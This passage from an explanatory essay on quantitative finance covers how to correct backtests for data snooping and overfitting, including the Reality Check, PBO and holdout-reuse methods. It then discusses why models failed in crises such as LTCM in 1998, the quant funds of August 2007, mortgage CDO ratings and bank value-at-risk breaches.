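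A researcher may know too much about the held-out years even before the first test. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) points out that any experienced researcher knows how markets behaved in the test period and may use that knowledge without noticing. Someone designing a strategy in 2026 knows that large US technology companies did well in 2023 and 2024, and will probably favor rules that would have bought them.

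Two years is also a short test, because the standard error of the Sharpe ratio over that period is 0.71. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would lose money in the holdout about one time in five, and a worthless strategy would score above 0.6 just as often. A longer holdout is more reliable but leaves less data for designing the strategy. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using a holdout with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly.

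### Walk-forward tests and cross-validation

A walk-forward test uses most of the history as test data. The simulation chooses a strategy using only earlier prices, trades it for the next day or month, and then chooses again. Sullivan, Timmermann and White ran this test with 7,846 trading rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1996 (*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, 1999). Each day, their simulation followed whichever rule had made the most money so far. It earned 14.9% a year before trading costs, compared with 17.2% for the rule that did best over the whole century.

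These profits depended on trading at the same closing price that produced the signal. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, the walk-forward return fell to 4.6%. Even without the delay, the return was 2.8% a year in the last ten years of the data. The same procedure lost 5.5% a year from 1984 to 1996 on S&P 500 futures, contracts that let traders bet cheaply on that index.

A walk-forward test selects rules using only the data available at each point in the simulation, but the researcher still decides with hindsight which rules to include. Sullivan and colleagues tried to limit this by including only rules that investors had used during a substantial part of the period. Even so, their best rule for 1939–1962 uses a volume-based indicator that Granville popularized only in 1963. A researcher can also run many walk-forward tests, with different rules or different amounts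 of past data, and report the best.

Cross-validation divides the history into blocks and holds out each block in turn, fitting the model on the rest. In finance, information can leak between blocks because observations overlap. Suppose a model predicts the return over the next 20 days, and the test block contains the predictions made on days 501 to 600. The prediction made on day 500 covers days 501 to 520, and the one from day 501 covers days 502 to 521. The two outcomes share 19 of 20 days, so a model trained on the first has already been fitted to most of the second.

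The remedy, called purging, is to delete training observations whose outcomes overlap with those in the test block. Here that means the 19 observations on each side of the block. Many researchers also leave a gap after the test block, because a 50-day average calculated on day 625 includes prices from the test period. Purging stops this leak, but it doesn't correct for running the whole procedure on 500 strategies and reporting the best.

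### White's Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test that does correct for the search. It asks how often the best of all the rules would look this good if none of them were really better than a benchmark, such as holding cash. The test works as follows:

1. For each rule, calculate the average daily return above the benchmark. Keep the highest average.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing stretches of consecutive days at random from the real one, until it is as long as the original. The stretches might average ten days, which preserves short-term patterns.
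3. For each rule, calculate the average return above the benchmark in the artificial history and subtract the rule's real average. The difference is due only to the luck of the draw. Keep the largest difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest difference exceeds the highest real average.

For instance, if the best rule beat cash by 0.05% a day and the largest difference exceeded 0.05% in 60 of 500 artificial histories, the p-value would be 12%.

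All the rules are tested on the same artificial history, so luck affects near-identical rules in nearly the same way. A thousand copies of one rule therefore raise the largest difference no more than a single copy does. The researcher needs the returns of every rule she tried, but she doesn't need to estimate the effective number of trials, which the deflated Sharpe ratio requires.

White demonstrated the test on 3,654 models for forecasting the next day's return on the S&P 500. Each model used a different set of three indicators out of 29, and the forecasts covered 758 days from 1991 to 1994. The best model had a p-value of 11% when tested alone and 37% after the correction. Someone else could continue this search later without knowing which models White had tried, using only the best result so far, the largest difference from each artificial history, and the random draws that produced those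 histories.

### A century of Dow Jones data

Sullivan and colleagues used the Reality Check to re-examine a 1992 study by Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron. That study had tested 26 popular trading rules on the Dow from 1897 to 1986, and every one of them beat holding cash. But investors may have made these rules popular because they happened to fit past prices. In that case, the relevant number of trials includes all the rules that investors had tried and forgotten. Sullivan and colleagues therefore searched 7,846 rules of the kinds that investors had used, including moving averages and rules based on recent highs and lows. The table shows the rule with the highest return in each period:

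| Data | Best rule's return, % a year | p-value if tested alone | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.7 | below 0.2% | below 0.2% |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4 | 0.4% | 34% |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4 | 4.2% | 91% |

Over the first 90 years, luck could not explain the best result, even in a search of this size. The rule that produced it, a five-day moving average, earned 2.8% a year before costs over the next ten years, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

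A rule therefore passed the Reality Check and then stopped working. The test assesses whether luck explains a historical result, and a rule can have a real advantage that later disappears. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that cheaper computing and trading may have removed the pattern. Leaving out 1987, the year of a stock market crash, did not change their conclusion.

Traders may also have been unable to earn some of the historical profit. Over the full century, the best rule made 63 trades a year, so trading costs above 0.27% a trade would have eliminated its profit, and costs were probably higher than that in the early decades. With the one-day delay, the best return fell from 17.2% to 7.8% but stayed significant. The best Sharpe ratio fell to 0.34, with a p-value of 26%.

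### Finding more than one good strategy

The Reality Check can be too strict when the search includes many bad rules. Step 3 subtracts each rule's real average, so a rule that lost heavily counts as if it had matched the benchmark. Adding hundreds of volatile, poor rules therefore makes a good rule look less surprising. Hansen's later version, the test for superior predictive ability, reduces the influence of rules that did significantly worse than the benchmark. It also divides each rule's result by its standard error, so the most volatile rules no longer dominate the maximum.

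Both tests check only whether the best rule beats the benchmark, but a firm may want to know which of its strategies to launch. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) presents a procedure that accepts every strategy that clears a threshold based on the whole search. It then removes the accepted strategies, calculates a lower threshold for the rest, and repeats until no more pass. In large samples, this keeps the chance of accepting even one strategy that doesn't truly beat the benchmark at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. Holm's method also relaxes its threshold in steps, but it doesn't account for how the strategies move together, so it tends to miss more good ones.

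Romano and Wolf applied their method to 105 hedge funds. They found none that beat the risk-free rate when they compared raw returns, but seven when they divided the returns by their standard errors.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues test the selection process instead of the winning strategy. They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the best strategy in one half of the data falls below the median candidate in the other half. They estimate it by cutting the history into an even number of blocks and trying every way of putting half the blocks in-sample.

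Here is an example with four strategies and four one-year blocks. For simplicity, it ranks strategies by average return instead of the Sharpe ratio.

| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| B | 9% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| D | 0% | 2% | 7% | −2% |

There are six ways to choose two years out of four:

| Years used to choose | Winner | Winner's average in those years | Winner's average in the other years | Winner's rank in the other years |
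|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 5.5% | 4.5% | 1st |
| 1 and 3 | A | 5.5% | 4.5% | 1st |
| 1 and 4 | B | 5.5% | 0.5% | 4th |
| 2 and 3 | A | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2nd |
| 2 and 4 | A | 4.5% | 5.5% | 1st |
| 3 and 4 | A | 4.5% | 5.5% | 1st |

The winner falls below the median in one split out of six, so the estimated probability is 17%. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks, which give 12,870 splits, and suggest rejecting a strategy if the probability is above 5%.

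If selection is useless, the winner should fall below the median on held-out data about half the time. Bailey and colleagues got 55% in the search described earlier, which tried 8,800 calendar rules on random prices. When they added a real rise to the first five days of each month, that figure fell to 13%.

The method uses only ranks, so it can miss a winner that keeps its rank but becomes unprofitable. Suppose a change in the market had lowered every strategy's return by six percentage points in years 3 and 4. An investor who chose A after the first two years would then have lost an average of 1.5% a year instead of gaining 4.5%. But because every return falls by the same amount, no rank changes in any split and the probability of overfitting is still 17%. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a strategy can have a low probability of overfitting and still be likely to lose money, and they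 recommend reporting the share of splits in which the winner loses money.

The estimated probability of overfitting also depends on which candidates are included. If the researcher adds four strategies that lose 5% every year, B moves from fourth out of four to fourth out of eight, which is above the median, and the probability drops from 17% to zero. A group of equally good strategies can have a high probability of overfitting, because luck determines which one comes first. Bailey and colleagues warn against searching for strategies that score well on this measure, since the search would overfit the measure.

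The estimate is less precise than one would expect from the number of splits. Bailey and colleagues put its standard error below half a percentage point for 16 blocks, but that calculation treats the 12,870 splits as independent, although they all reuse the same 16 blocks. Their simulations, in which the average error was about two points, are also of limited use because they fixed each strategy's Sharpe ratio over the whole sample. This forces a strategy's good and bad halves to offset each other, as in the shifted random walks described earlier.

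### Limiting what researchers learn

A firm can make a holdout last longer by revealing less about it. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, proposed rules for researchers that, according to Macrosynergy's *Modern backtesting with integrity*, include choosing the data before starting, limiting the number of attempts, and accepting that a model's performance will decline rather than repeatedly adjusting the model.

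Another option is to have a separate team keep the reserved data and report only whether each strategy passes. Suppose a researcher may submit up to five strategies and must stop at the first pass. Her fifth submission can then depend on the reserved data only through the fact that the first four failed. This is equivalent to listing all five in advance, so a Bonferroni correction for five tests is enough. If she saw a daily profit chart after each attempt, she could adapt the next strategy to it in countless ways, and correcting for five tests would no longer be enough.

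*Thresholdout*, an algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), allows more questions about the same holdout. Suppose a researcher asks how often a rule correctly predicts whether the market will rise or fall. The algorithm compares the rule's success rate on the training data with its rate on the holdout. If the threshold is three percentage points and the rates are 54% and 53%, they are close enough that it returns the training rate, 54%. If they are 58% and 50%, it returns the holdout rate with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The algorithm also adds random noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to work out the holdout rate from borderline answers.

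The strength of the guarantee depends on the budget divided by the product of the noise and the number of observations. To allow ten times as many deductions with the same protection, the researcher needs ten times as much data or ten times as much noise. Both are a problem in finance. Arnott and colleagues call the shortage of data there a crucial limitation on machine learning. Five years of daily returns measure a success rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points, so extra noise could easily hide a small advantage.

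### Counting only new returns

Even when a holdout's results are hidden, researchers remember what happened in the market during those years. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol called Promote, which avoids this problem by counting only returns that arrive after someone registers a strategy. Registration fixes the code, the settings and the assumed trading costs, and any later change creates a new strategy that starts with no evidence.

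The protocol measures evidence by how much money an imaginary gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting each day that the strategy will make money after costs. If the strategy has no edge, these bets are at best fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always stopped at $20 would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. This limit holds however long the betting continues, so researchers can check the result every day without increasing the risk of a false success.

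Multiple strategies share the 5% risk of a false success. With 24 equal shares, each gambler has to reach 24 × $20, or $480. A researcher can also register strategies later, after looking at old data, as long as all the shares ever assigned, including those of abandoned strategies, add up to no more than one.

Benhamou and colleagues tested this on 24 combinations of calendar rules and asset groups, such as buying share funds at the turn of the month. They created 3,000 histories with no edge by randomly reversing the signs of real daily returns. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated every day from day 63, produced at least one false success in 94.5% of these histories, while Promote produced none.

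The ordinary test was a weak comparison because it didn't correct for the 24 rules or the daily checks, and Benhamou and colleagues say they chose it because it is common, not because it is defensible. A single test at the end of the period, with the same $480 threshold, also produced no false successes, so Promote's advantage over that test is that it can stop early.

In another experiment, a program registered random series that had strong recent results. Repeated ordinary tests then gave a false success in 93.1% of runs, compared with 1.8% for Promote. Choosing series by past performance did not undermine Promote because that performance did not count as evidence.

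Promote needs a lot of data to detect a real edge. Benhamou and colleagues added edges of different sizes to the simulated returns and ran the protocol for 2,868 trading days, or about 11 years:

| Edge before costs, % a year | Runs that detected it | Median trading days to detection | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0% | – | – |
| 9.6 | 8% | 2,568 | 10.2 |
| 14.4 | 70% | 2,327 | 9.2 |
| 19.2 | 99% | 1,743 | 6.9 |
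| 28.8 | 100% | 1,049 | 4.2 |

The median times in the table cover only the runs that detected the edge. For an edge of 14.4%, 30% of runs had not detected it after 11 years, so the typical wait is longer than the nine years shown.

When Benhamou and colleagues replayed real prices from 2015 to May 2026, Promote approved none of the 24 rules, and the most successful gambler never had more than $1.93. Repeated ordinary tests approved one rule in January 2016, which lost 0.9% a year over the whole period. Promote does not appear to have rejected any valuable rules, since only two made money and the better one earned less than 0.1% a year. However, the researchers chose the rules and dates after the fact, so this replay was itself a backtest.

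Approval also does not guarantee that a strategy still works. The gambler's winnings accumulate, so a strategy could build up most of its evidence in five good years, lose its edge, and still cross the threshold before its losses erased the earlier gains. Benhamou and colleagues suggest that approvals should expire and that each renewal should require new returns and a new share of the error budget.

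Larger searches take even longer to test. If a million strategies shared the 5% equally, each gambler would have to reach $20 million instead of $480. Because winnings compound, this takes only two to three times as long, but an edge that took nine years to detect among 24 strategies would take more than 20 years to detect among a million.

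## Why did models with good historical records fail in crises?

The tests described so far check whether luck could explain a strategy's past results. A strategy can also earn real profits for years and then lose most of its investors' money within weeks. This happened to a famous hedge fund in 1998 and, less severely, to many computer-driven funds in August 2007. Soon afterwards, mortgage securities with top ratings collapsed, and banks' daily trading losses far exceeded their risk models' predictions.

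### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in early 1994. Many of its positions were convergence trades, in which an investor buys one asset, sells short a similar but more expensive one, and waits for the prices to meet. Suppose one government bond costs 99 and a nearly identical one costs 100. The trade earns 1 when the gap closes, whether bond prices overall rise or fall.

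Because such gains are small, a fund has to borrow heavily to make them worthwhile. An investor who puts up $4 of her own money for every $100 of bonds earns 25% when a $1 gap between the prices closes. But if the gap first widens to $3, she loses half her money. If it widens to $5, she has nothing left, even if the prices meet a month later.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of US regulators, examined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). LTCM earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and almost 20% in 1997. These were live returns, so they had none of the faults of a backtest. At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to investors, leaving $4.8 billion of capital, but it apparently did not reduce its positions. By the end of August 1998, it held more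 than $125 billion of assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year.

LTCM claimed that its fund was about as risky as owning the S&P 500 without borrowing, and almost uncorrelated with shares. That claim depends on how often different trades lose money at the same time. If a fund holds 100 equal trades with no correlation between them, the portfolio is a tenth as volatile as a single trade. If the correlation rises to 0.3, the portfolio is 55% as volatile as a single trade.

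On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones that were easy to sell. The price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow widened in many countries at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion during August, 44% of its capital at the end of July. If its volatility had been like the S&P 500's, say 20% a year, this would have been a loss of 7.6 monthly standard deviations. Under a bell curve, a loss that large should occur less than once in a trillion years, so LTCM's estimate of its risk was clearly wrong.

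The Working Group concluded that LTCM had spread its money across many markets but had made much the same bet in all of them. The fund was betting that investors would demand less extra return for holding assets that were risky or hard to sell. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, also blames this concentration, as well as LTCM's use of too short a history to estimate risk.

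Borrowing made it hard to recover from the first losses. If a fund with assets of 25 and capital of 1 loses 1% of its assets, its capital falls to 0.75, and it must sell 24% of its assets to return to a ratio of 25 to 1. After the same fall, a fund with assets of 2 and capital of 1 would have to sell only 1%. LTCM could not sell much without moving prices against itself, because it held over 5% of all outstanding contracts in several futures markets and well over 10% in a few. At the end of August, it had $2.3 billion of capital left and assets of about 54 times that amount.

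Lenders and trading partners then demanded more collateral, and by September 21 the fund was at risk of default within days. On September 23, fourteen firms that had dealt with LTCM agreed to invest $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund, leaving its previous owners with 10%. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the negotiations but did not supply the money.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

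Many hedge funds use computer models to buy some shares and sell short others of equal value, so that a rise or fall in the whole market should barely affect them. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful of these lost more than they ever had. Press reports put their losses since the start of the month at 5% to 30%. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

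The funds kept their positions secret, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, with larger positions for larger differences from the average. For example, if three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3% yesterday, it sells the first short, buys an equal amount of the third, and ignores the second. It makes money when part of yesterday's price movement reverses.

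Researchers published this strategy in 1990, and Khandani and Lo tested it on US shares from January 1995 to August 2007, so the original design could not have been fitted to those data. Before trading costs, its Sharpe ratio was at least 3.46 in every full year. Even at 3.46 every year from 1995 to 2006, its t-statistic would have been 12, while the best of a billion worthless strategies would be expected to reach 6.1. The strategy would therefore have passed any reasonable correction for the number of trials.

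Trading costs might have erased the historical profits of the strategy Khandani and Lo tested. In 1995 it would have traded about 4,800 stocks every day, which they say was not feasible. They used the strategy to detect pressure on similar funds and did not recommend it as an investment.

The strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006, while more money flowed into funds of this type. A manager who wanted to keep earning the 1998 return in 2006 would have needed leverage of about eight to one. By the convention for these funds, this means $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for each $1 of capital. The table shows what happened to the simulated strategy, and to $100 of capital if the fund returned to eight-to-one leverage each evening:

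| Date in August 2007 | Return with $1 bought and $1 sold short per $1 of capital | Return at eight-to-one leverage | $100 of capital becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.40 |
| 8th | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.60 |
| 9th | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.90 |
| 10th | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.60 |

At the lower leverage, the strategy lost 6.85% over three days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 volatility. At eight-to-one leverage, a fund that started with $100 lost a quarter of its capital. If it had halved its positions on the evening of the 9th, it would have finished the 10th with about $84, compared with $75 if it had sold everything.

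### Were the funds forced to sell?

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps because it had lost money on mortgages and needed cash. This meant selling the shares it owned and buying back those it had sold short, which lowered the prices of the first group and raised those of the second. Every fund with similar positions therefore lost money. Some then reduced their own positions, which caused further losses.

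Several facts support this. The S&P 500 rose on August 7 and 8, so ordinary market news is an unlikely cause of the strategy's first losses. The losses were largest in shares of mostly mid-sized companies, which a large fund of this type would probably trade because the strategy earned little on the biggest companies and the smallest ones are hard to trade in quantity. The quick rebound also suggests temporary selling pressure, since bad news about the companies should have affected their prices for longer.

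In a follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for signs of hurried selling in trading volume. They ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 index on five common predictors, such as recent price rises and the ratio of accounting value to market value. Funds that use these predictors mostly trade companies near the top and bottom of the rankings, so if they were selling in a hurry, trading should have increased most at those two ends. In early August 2007, a company's distance from the middle of the rankings explained over 10% of the variation in trading volume between companies. It had never explained more than 5% before July that year.

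The trading volume makes it likely that similar portfolios were being sold, but it doesn't show who started the selling or whether anyone was forced to sell. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records and acknowledge that managers may have chosen to reduce risk without realizing how many others held the same positions. In the second paper, they also partly blame market makers, firms that normally buy when others need to sell. From August 8, these firms appear to have withdrawn some of their money, so each sale moved prices further.

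Crowding, where many funds hold the same positions, can hurt any popular strategy. Khandani and Lo imagine a fund that buys companies with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even ones. The rule has no economic meaning, but if several large funds used it and one closed its positions quickly, the others would lose money just as they would with a sensible rule.

In August 1998, while LTCM was losing almost half its capital, the simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress. Anyone who tested it on that crisis would have concluded that trouble in the bond market did not affect it. By 2007, funds that traded both mortgages and shares had become more important, and share-trading funds had more money and probably more leverage, so a test on the 1998 crisis no longer showed how the strategy would perform in the next one.

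### Mortgage securities: how a small error overturns a top rating

A bank can turn a pool of risky loans into securities that are mostly safer than the loans. It sells ranked claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only when the tranches below it are worthless. Many of these securities are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs.

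*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two bonds to show how a senior tranche's risk depends on default correlation. Each bond has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both bonds default. If defaults are independent, the probability that both default is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With three bonds and three tranches, the senior tranche's risk falls to 0.1%. But if the bonds always default together, the senior tranche has the same 10% risk as each bond.

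The senior tranche is therefore very sensitive to errors. If the bonds' true default rate is 15% instead of the estimated 10%, the risk of the senior tranche rises from 1% to 2.25% with two bonds, and from 0.1% to 0.34% with three. If the 10% estimate is right but defaults in the two-bond case have a correlation of 0.1, the chance that both bonds default is 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09, or 1.9%, almost double the original figure.

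Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, in which case investors recovered half its value. In each pool, the junior tranche covered losses up to 6%, a middle tranche covered losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche covered the rest. They also combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way, which made a "CDO-squared". This table shows how the ratings change when the original estimates are wrong, leaving out plus and minus signs:

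| Tranche | Rating with original estimates | Default rate of 7.5% | Default rate of 10% | Default rate of 12.5% | Correlation setting of 40% | Correlation setting of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, single pool | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB | B |
| Senior, single pool | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A | BBB |
| Middle, CDO-squared | AAA | BBB | below the scale | below the scale | B | C |
| Senior, CDO-squared | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA | AAA |

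The middle tranche of the CDO-squared starts with the top rating. If the default rate is 7.5% instead of 5%, the tranche's rating falls to the lower part of the investment-grade range, although the underlying bonds stay in the BB range. At 10%, the tranche loses half its expected payoff.

The errors in correlation are larger than they may appear. The paper describes its original setting of 20% as the correlation between defaults, but its published results match a model in which 0.2 is the weight of a shared factor in each bond's fortunes. The correlation between two bonds' fortunes is then 0.2², or 4%. Raising the setting to 40% raises this correlation to 16%, a fourfold increase. An analyst could still make an error of that size if she had data only from years when few borrowers defaulted.

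Historical data on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, were scarce. Annual subprime lending had grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. If all the loans in a sample date from years of rising house prices, they contain almost no information about what happens when prices fall, even if the sample has a million loans and may seem large enough to measure a 5% default rate almost exactly.

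In March 2007, an investment firm asked the rating agency Fitch about its model. According to the firm's chief executive, quoted by Coval and colleagues, the model assumed that house prices would keep rising by low or middling single-digit percentages, as they had for 50 years. Fitch's staff said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long period, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% or 2% for a long period. In that case, the damage might reach securities rated AA or AAA.

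When house prices fell, many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth, and defaults rose across the country. In 2007 Moody's, another rating agency, downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by assets such as mortgages. Twenty-seven of 30 AAA tranches that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote that year later fell to junk ratings. By August 2008, an index of BBB-rated subprime mortgage securities from early 2007 traded at about 5 cents on the dollar.

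Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, also blame statistical models that did not allow for many defaults at once in an economic downturn. They add that CDOs resembled one another, so one error in a model could affect the ratings of many securities.

Bad incentives also contributed, because the banks that issued the securities paid the agencies to rate them. One analyst complained to a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Her complaint suggests that some agency staff knew the ratings were too generous, so honest errors in estimating defaults cannot fully explain the crisis.

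### Bank risk limits

Banks also test the models they use to measure their trading risk. A bank calculates its value-at-risk, the one-day loss it expects to exceed only rarely, and then counts how often its losses were larger. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate 99% value-at-risk on two or three days, and an accurate 95% value-at-risk on about twelve or thirteen.

*VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article on the website Risk.net, lists the breaches at five banks in the third quarter of 2007. The last column shows how many to expect from an accurate model over 63 trading days:

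| Bank | Limit | Breaches in the quarter | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3.2 |

UBS's count is far too high to be due to chance, while Goldman's five breaches could easily be. Lehman Brothers had almost exactly the expected number, and it went bankrupt a year later. Counting breaches is a poor test of whether a bank will survive because it ignores how large the losses are. A loss $1 over the limit and a loss $1 billion over it each count as one breach.

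UBS reported no breaches from 1998 to 2006, then 29 in 2007 and 50 in 2008. An accurate 99% limit should be breached on about 1% of trading days, or about 22 times over those first nine years. If breaches were independent, the chance of getting none would have been less than one in a billion, so the model had been overstating daily risk for years. A supervisor who checked only for too many breaches would have missed this error.

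Other banks had the same problem as UBS. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that large banks' limits were highly conservative before the crisis, but that breaches were too frequent and came in clusters during it. Their 2017 paper, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that the limits were again too conservative after the crisis. *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* (Tran and Tran) found that limits at seven large international banks were also too conservative before and after the crisis. Its results for the crisis period were mixed, with some banks still overstating their risk.

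One cause was slow updating. UBS estimated its risk from five years of data, so 50 turbulent days made up only 4% of the sample. If daily volatility triples, an estimate that weights every day equally rises only about 15% in the next 50 days. During those 50 days, a 99% limit that was accurate before the change would fail on roughly one day in five, which is about how often UBS's limit failed in 2008.

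O'Brien and Szerszen also tested GARCH models, which raise their estimate of volatility soon after large price movements. During the crisis, these models had fewer breaches than the banks' models, and the breaches did not cluster. But faster updating would not have made UBS's mortgage securities safe, because a model that responds to daily price changes has little to respond to until prices move. UBS wrote down the value of its subprime investments by $18.7 billion in 2007 and another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

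### What the historical data left out

Some events are missing from a historical sample because they are rare. Suppose a strategy suffers a disastrous loss once every 20 years on average, at random times. A five-year backtest will contain no such loss 78% of the time, and a ten-year backtest 61% of the time. A ten-year backtest without such a loss shows, with 95% confidence, only that these losses happen less often than about once every 3.3 years on average.

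A longer history would help with this problem. LTCM might have estimated its risks better with data from earlier crises, and a rating agency could have studied regions or countries where house prices had fallen. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, recommends more emphasis on stress tests, which calculate the loss from an imagined event without estimating its probability. In the bond example, an investor can calculate that she would lose half her capital if every price gap tripled at once, whether or not that has ever happened.

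If a strategy becomes risky because many funds adopt it, even a long price history from before then won't show the risk. Selling by one fund could cause the losses of August 2007 only because many funds held similar portfolios by that time. A backtest could have used correct share prices and a sound trading rule and still missed this risk, because it left out other investors' positions and assumed that the fund could sell its own without affecting prices.

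The ratings also changed mortgage lending. Demand for AAA securities made it cheaper and easier to borrow, so lenders made riskier loans and house prices rose further. Default rates from the 1990s came from borrowers who had faced stricter checks. As investors relied more on those rates, new loans became less like the ones the rates were based on.

Funds and regulators can look for crowding by collecting data on investors' positions. Khandani and Lo had to use indirect signs, such as the strategy's falling profits and the growing correlation between different kinds of hedge fund. The correlation between an index of multi-strategy funds and an index of emerging-market funds rose from 7% in 1994–2000 to 52% in 2001–2007. But funds can become more correlated for reasons other than crowding, such as exposure to the same ordinary market movements. In 2007 no regulator was responsible for monitoring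 the risks that hedge funds as a group posed to the financial system.

### From a moderate error to ruin

Leverage made all of these errors more costly. In the table for August 2007, the simulated fund lost about 7% in three days at the lower level of leverage and 25% at eight to one. An investor who misjudges a price gap by two percentage points loses half her capital if her assets are 25 times her capital, but only 4% if they are twice her capital.

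When a risk doesn't show up in a fund's record, the smooth record also encourages borrowing, because a fund with low measured volatility can take on more debt and still appear to meet its risk limit. Banks had a similar incentive with AAA securities, because international rules required half as much capital against them as against other investment-grade securities. If the AAA rating was wrong, the bank therefore also had less capital to absorb the loss.

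One remedy is to treat the estimates as uncertain. Coval and colleagues recommend this for credit ratings, and the two-bond example shows why. Suppose the bonds' default rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that both bonds default is now the average of 0.25% and 2.25%, or 1.25%, instead of 1%. With five bonds, the chance that all default is almost four times as high as when the rate is known to be 10%. If models included this uncertainty, fewer securities would qualify for the top rating, and fewer funds could justify high leverage.

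These causes are separate from selection bias. An investor could choose a single strategy in advance, test it once on sound data, and still be ruined by an event missing from the sample, by other investors' sales, or by too much debt. Correcting for the number of trials would not help her, since she ran only one. The deflated Sharpe ratio accounts for skewness and extreme returns, but only those in the data. Even a record made up entirely of new returns, as in the Promote protocol, can cover only a run of quiet years.

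Searching many strategies makes the problem worse. Strategies that happened to avoid a disaster during the sample have higher Sharpe ratios than equally risky ones that suffered one, so a search tends to choose them. Someone can also knowingly sell a strategy whose rare losses have not yet occurred.

### Does a later recovery vindicate the model?

Managers sometimes defend a failed model by pointing out that prices later moved as it had predicted. The best evidence for this defense comes from August 2007. Khandani and Lo's strategy recovered most of its losses within the week of August 6 to 10 and ended it down only 0.43% at the lower level of leverage. The rebound suggests that the relationship between share prices that the strategy relied on still held.

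A leveraged fund might not have been able to wait for the rebound, because its lenders could demand repayment on August 9 and its investors could withdraw their money. A backtest that uses weekly returns would show an ordinary week and miss the three-day loss of a quarter of the capital. It may measure the trading signal correctly, but it does not test whether a fund trading on that signal with borrowed money would have survived.

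A manager also could not know on August 9 that prices would recover the next day. Portfolios based on the ratio of accounting value to market value recovered on August 10 too, but they had been falling since early July, and Khandani and Lo found signs in their second paper that funds kept selling such portfolios until the end of the year. Doubling one's position after every loss would have worked well on August 9 but badly over the following months.

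Whether investors in mortgage securities could wait out their losses depended on the tranche. In Coval and colleagues' simulation, doubling the default rate from 5% to 10% lowers the rating of a single pool's senior tranche from AAA to A, but reduces its expected payoff by only 0.01%. An investor who bought that tranche without borrowing could reasonably ignore a temporary fall in its market price. The same increase in defaults halves the expected payoff of the CDO-squared's AAA-rated middle tranche, and investors could not recover that loss by waiting.

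When prices recover, the gains go to whoever still holds the positions. After LTCM's rescue, 90% of any later gains belonged to the fourteen firms that had supplied new capital, so the original investors could have been right about every price gap and still have recovered little of what they lost.

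## Can someone without skill produce a convincing record?

Someone without skill can produce a convincing record by selling insurance against a rare event. The seller collects a premium every month and reports steady profits until the event occurs and costs her more than she has earned. Investors call this danger hidden tail risk because the large loss is not yet in the record.

### A fund that sold insurance against market falls

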